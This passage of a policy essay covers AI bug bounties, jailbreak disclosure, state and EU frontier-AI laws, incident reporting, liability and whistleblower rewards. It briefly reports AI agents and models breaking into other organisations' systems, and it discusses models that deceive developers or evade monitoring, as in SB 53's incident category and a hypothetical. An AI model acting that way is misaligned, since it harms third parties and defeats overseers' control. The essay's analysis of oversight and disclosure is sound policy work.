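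- take no legal action against the tester and make no report to the authorities, even if the tester bypassed technical protections
- make known that the research was in good faith if someone else sues.

People lose this protection if they act in bad faith. According to the statement, bad faith may include withholding a finding until the company pays or copying a model to build a competing product.

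The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a pharmacy's chatbot runs on another developer's model, the pharmacy can't authorise tests of that model. The statement also doesn't explicitly promise to keep a tester's account open, which was the aim of the earlier proposal for a technical safe harbour. It doesn't widen the scope of a bounty either, so a tester who is protected from a lawsuit may still earn nothing.

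It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne named none at the launch, although each adopter's page shows a badge. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), based on unpublished data, found HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research at 171 of the 590 programmes that one researcher's account could see. New programmes get the older version by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version, so it is probably rarer. Anthropic runs its model-safety bounty on HackerOne, but that doesn't show that it has adopted the AI safe harbour.

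Many companies write their own terms instead. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67 per cent of policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that didn't. Yet Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. These findings are compatible because a clause may protect only some kinds of test. For example, CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's security policy defines good-faith research as testing information systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. A study of dosage errors might not qualify under that definition.

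### Who chooses the questions?

A developer that sets the scope of its own bounty can leave out the flaws that would embarrass it most. It also has a legitimate reason to keep the scope narrow, because a bounty needs a test that both sides can understand in advance, and "the model behaved badly" is too vague. Anthropic and OpenAI made jailbreaks suitable for bounties by fixing the questions and scoring the answers. They could write similar tests for medical advice in 50 languages, so their choice to focus on biology reflects their priorities as well as the limits of the method.

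It is also hard to decide whom to pay when many findings are similar. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but Brown and Jaycox say it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. They planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which would pay for the work without anyone having to decide who reported a jailbreak first.

A developer can accept reports about every kind of flaw and pay for only some of them. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track harmful content through a dedicated channel, though they don't argue that it belongs in bounties. Eight vendors in their study, including OpenAI at the time, had an unpaid channel for AI problems outside their main programme. Such a channel would get a report of the Swahili dose to someone who could act on it, but few people would run 2,000 prompts without pay.

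Outsiders can also choose what to test. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for getting past the safeguards of several leading companies' models (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest like this can compare developers, which no developer's own bounty does. But an organiser that relies on those developers for access or money would have a reason to avoid tests that could embarrass them.

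### What a non-disclosure agreement hides

Anthropic and OpenAI have a good reason to keep biology jailbreaks secret. A published jailbreak could help someone do serious harm, and it might still work on another company's model after the first company has blocked it.

Total secrecy can leave other developers exposed, because the same jailbreak may work on their models. Under Anthropic's terms, a participant can't warn a second developer about a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even if both companies' models have the weakness. Longpre and his colleagues designed their coordination centre for this situation. An exception for confidential reports to other developers would reduce the danger without making anything public.

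A finder who signs a non-disclosure agreement also can't threaten to publish, so the developer doesn't face the deadline pressure that a software vendor does. The public then depends on the developer to say how many jailbreaks people found and how long the repairs took. Those figures would be of little help to an attacker, so both companies could release them regularly and keep the prompts secret.

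AI developers, including Anthropic, don't always demand silence. CyberScoop reports that under its policy for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose" and asks only to coordinate the timing. Brown and Jaycox describe Google's position as "we buy bugs, not silence". A tester who wants to keep the right to publish can also stay out of a confidential bounty, but gives up the reward and the free access.

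Publication doesn't guarantee a response either. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported one researcher's unconfirmed claim that Anthropic had not answered his emails about ways to bypass its safeguards, some of which he had described in July.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

OpenAI once excluded problems with its models' behaviour from its bounty because they are not flaws "that can be fixed directly" (quoted in Piao and colleagues). Brown and Jaycox give a similar reason for leaving out jailbreaks, since any model may have an infinite number of them.

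If that is right, paying for jailbreaks one at a time could be a waste. Suppose there are 1,000 ways past a safeguard and a developer buys ten of them for $35,000 each. If it fixes only those ten, it has spent $350,000 and 990 remain. But if each report helps it train a filter that also blocks 49 similar techniques, it blocks half of them for the same money. The value of the bounty depends on how many other jailbreaks each repair blocks, which the developer can check by testing the new filter on jailbreaks left out of its training.

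Duplicate reports can show roughly how many flaws are left. If two separate groups each find ten jailbreaks and five are the same, a standard estimate puts the total at about 20 (10 × 10 ÷ 5). If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the easy ones. The method also requires someone to judge which jailbreaks are the same, which Google's staff found hard. Even so, a developer that sees few duplicates has reason to doubt that fixing jailbreaks one by one will make its model safe.

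A report can be worth paying for even when the developer can't fix the flaw. If a model gets drug doses wrong in Swahili, the developer can have the product show the official dosage leaflet or decline dosage questions in that language. It can also tell users and app makers how often the model makes this mistake, so that a pharmacy could decide not to rely on it. But a bounty only gets the information to the developer, which may prefer not to pass it on.

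## What do AI laws require developers to disclose, and what do they reward?

A developer that learns of a flaw through a bounty does not have to tell the public or the government unless a law requires it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws for the most powerful AI models. These laws penalize developers for failing to disclose but offer them little reward for disclosing. US lawmakers have proposed rewards for disclosure and heavier liability.

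### What developers publish when little is required

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on how much they publish about their models, from training data to effects on users. The December 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

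The researchers had changed some of the questions and companies, so the fall is hard to interpret. The gap between companies in the same year is more informative. IBM published nearly everything on the list, so the other companies probably published less in large part by choice.

Under the unravelling theory, customers should treat silence as a bad sign, which should push secretive companies to disclose more. That has not happened, perhaps because customers care more about how well a model works than how the developer trained it. The index measures openness, not safety, so a low score does not mean a model is dangerous.

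California's lawmakers made a similar complaint about safety information in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. They wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the state bills that became law mostly mirrored industry practice, while more demanding bills failed. It will therefore be hard to tell how much of what developers now publish is due to the laws.

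### Four laws compared

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such models must report certain incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and control catastrophic risks.

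New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet those duties.

| Law | What developers must publish | Who receives incident reports, and how fast | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
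|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Safety framework; a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | State emergency office, within 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | State financial regulator, within 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
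| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus information about audits | State emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed | EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

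California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This starting point gives a developer some reason to investigate slowly.

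The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. According to IRMI, only the attorney general can enforce the New York law, so victims cannot sue under it.

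### Rules about plans, not results

Most of these duties are procedural mandates or duties to provide information. The safety framework is a management-based rule, since each large developer writes its own plan and must follow it. Illinois's audit is also a procedural mandate. The reports on new models, the incident reports and the regular summaries of risks from internal use provide information.

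None of the three state laws contains a performance standard. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's code comes a little closer to regulating results, because developers that sign it must define their own acceptable level of risk and stay within it.

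Coglianese and Crum think management-based rules suit AI because the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. They compare fixed rules to roadside guardrails, which work because designers know where the cars will go. They compare management-based rules to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects passers-by only if someone holds the other end. A developer would have to look for risks, act on what it found and keep doing so as its models changed, and officials would have to check that it did.

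Their case is strongest where nobody yet knows which precautions work and where results are very hard to measure, as with catastrophic risk. But the record in food, chemicals and offshore drilling shows how easily firms can treat planning as paperwork, and SB 53 does little to prevent that. California's emergency office must review developers' incident reports, but the law gives no official the job of deciding whether a framework is good enough.

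SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework, so a vague framework is legally safer than one that commits to specific tests.

Illinois's audit should make it harder for developers to ignore their own plans. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from transparency to independent verification. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a "compliance audit", so an auditor might find that a developer had fully complied with a weak plan. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

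In a letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

### Which incidents count

California requires a report if one of four things happens:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
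- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category can apply before anyone gets hurt, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception.

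Several serious incidents in 2026 might not have met this definition. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies. If nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion, only the deception category could have made these incidents reportable in California.

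The developers disclosed these incidents anyway, which is encouraging. But several outside organisations knew, or could have found out, that someone had broken into their systems. A developer has less reason to reveal an incident that only its own staff could notice.

The EU's rule may be broader. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but its definition was written for finished AI systems and concentrates on harm to people, property, infrastructure and legal rights. The EU's code of practice also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline for reporting them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds this broader reading persuasive because reporting is meant to reduce the gap between what companies and governments know, but it acknowledges that the code does not bind the courts.

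None of the four laws clearly requires a developer to report the wrong Swahili dose from the earlier example before it harms someone. If a patient died, the EU's duty might apply, but California's probably would not. Aviation and railway regulators ask for reports of near misses so that they can act before an accident, but these AI laws mostly don't cover near misses.

California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and a developer must publish a way for people to contact it. However, the emergency office isn't required to review reports from the public, and nobody pays for them.

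### What an honest report can cost

SB 53 does not reduce penalties for developers that report early. Its fines depend on the severity of the violation, up to a fixed maximum of $1 million, while New York and Illinois raise the maximum for repeat violations. None of these penalty scales includes a stated discount like the one in the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy.

Suppose a model evades its developer's monitoring, and the developer then finds that it had skipped a check promised in its framework. If the developer reports the incident and officials discover the skipped check, it could pay a fine of up to $1 million. If it stays silent and officials find out, it could pay up to $1 million for the skipped check and up to another $1 million for failing to report. With both fines at the maximum, staying silent is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 50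 per cent. Halving the fine for the skipped check when developers report promptly would lower that threshold to 25 per cent.

A large developer would probably worry more about publicity than about the fine. California gives it some reason to report by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. The emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. It may pass reports to other parts of government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

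SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, but it does not stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general, as the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. US aviation regulators instead had pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish anyone.

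SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This makes it safer to publish an assessment that later proves wrong.

In the EU, reporting a serious incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Act keeps the information confidential. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and it has told companies that sign the code to expect "increased trust". Both reward companies for joining the code, not for reporting early. When national authorities set fines for many other AI systems, the AI Act requires them to consider whether the firm reported its own violation, but its article on fines for general-purpose models does not mention self-reporting.

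### Immunity in exchange for documentation

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a much larger reward in June 2025. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors their AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification before releasing the product, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. The developer would also have to tell professionals clearly about known limitations and ways the product can fail.

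The proposed RISE Act is stricter than California's SB 53 about what a developer can leave out. SB 53 allows redactions to protect any trade secret. Under the RISE Act, a developer could redact the model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and it would not apply when members of the public use a chatbot themselves. A developer that found a serious new way for its product to fail would have 30 days to update the documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm caused by the failure to update.

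If pharmacists received the 10,000 wrong answers a year from the earlier Swahili dose example, they would receive about 820 of them during the 30 days. The developer could remain immune from liability for any resulting harm unless its conduct was reckless. After the update, pharmacists would know not to rely on the model for Swahili, a benefit that no current bounty provides.

The offer rewards developers for revealing flaws more than for finding them. They must disclose "known" limitations, and the 30 days begin only when they discover a failure, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a model card at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which helps only if those peers test thoroughly.

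An injured patient might also have nobody to sue. The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that professionals would remain responsible for their advice, but a pharmacist who took reasonable care might not be liable, and the developer might be immune.

Congress has shown little interest in the RISE Act. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action after introduction, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows it still in committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

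A narrower reward, legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats, may have better prospects. A federal draft from June 2026 would extend the existing protection, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### Inspectors, lawsuits and insurance

The SAFE AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and let states pass stronger laws, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

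The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two rival bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent organisations for testing.

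The draft's main advantage over the state laws is that an evaluator who runs the tests does not have to wait for the developer to report the results. But the government would need to hire people who could earn much more at the companies they inspect. Most of the measures also would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. In the meantime, the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

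The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company could seek compensation from the agent's developer. The RISE Act's immunity mainly concerns the clients of professionals rather than third parties, so Congress could in principle adopt parts of both.

Other proposals would also expand liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model strict liability bill, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to pass the cost to others or to force victims into private arbitration.

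In Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability gives firms a reason to test their products even if they must disclose the results. But under any form of liability, a developer may avoid writing down test results that a victim's lawyer could later obtain.

The other weakness is that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes requiring developers to carry insurance and having courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the developer had also risked a disaster too large to insure. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money.

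Insurers could reward disclosure before any accident by charging less to developers that share their test results and accept an audit. But insurers have few past losses on which to base prices, and some would rather not cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

### Protecting informants or paying them

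Employees may know about a danger that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or an appropriate manager. Developers may not punish these employees or use contracts to prevent such disclosures. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

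The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois protects whistleblowers too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but CSIS notes that the RAISE Act does not. In the EU, a general whistleblower directive now covers violations of the AI Act.

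None of these laws pays informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays them through a programme that Congress authorised in 2010. Someone whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion. Employees of an AI developer can already use the programme, but only if the company has broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about safety.

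Paying informants seems to bring out more information. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied how alleged frauds at large US companies came to light. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In health care, another federal law lets informants share the money the government recovers. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

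Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) tested the SEC's programme more directly. The programme changed less for companies whose employees could already earn rewards under state laws. Relative to those companies, the estimated likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent at the others. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can count undetected fraud, but this comparison is better than a before-and-after one.

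A similar programme would achieve little under the state AI laws, because their fines are too small. A share of 10 to 30 per cent of a $1 million fine is $100,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk their career. A fine of exactly $1 million would not meet the SEC's threshold. The same share of the hypothetical $1.5 billion EU fine would be $150 million to $450 million. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Fines of that size could also support substantial rewards.

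A reward set as a share of the fine also pays nothing for revealing a danger that breaks no rule. Since the state laws set no limit on risk, an employee could reveal that a model was dangerous and earn nothing because the developer had followed its framework. A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum, as a bug bounty does, but it would then have the same trouble sorting through reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people.
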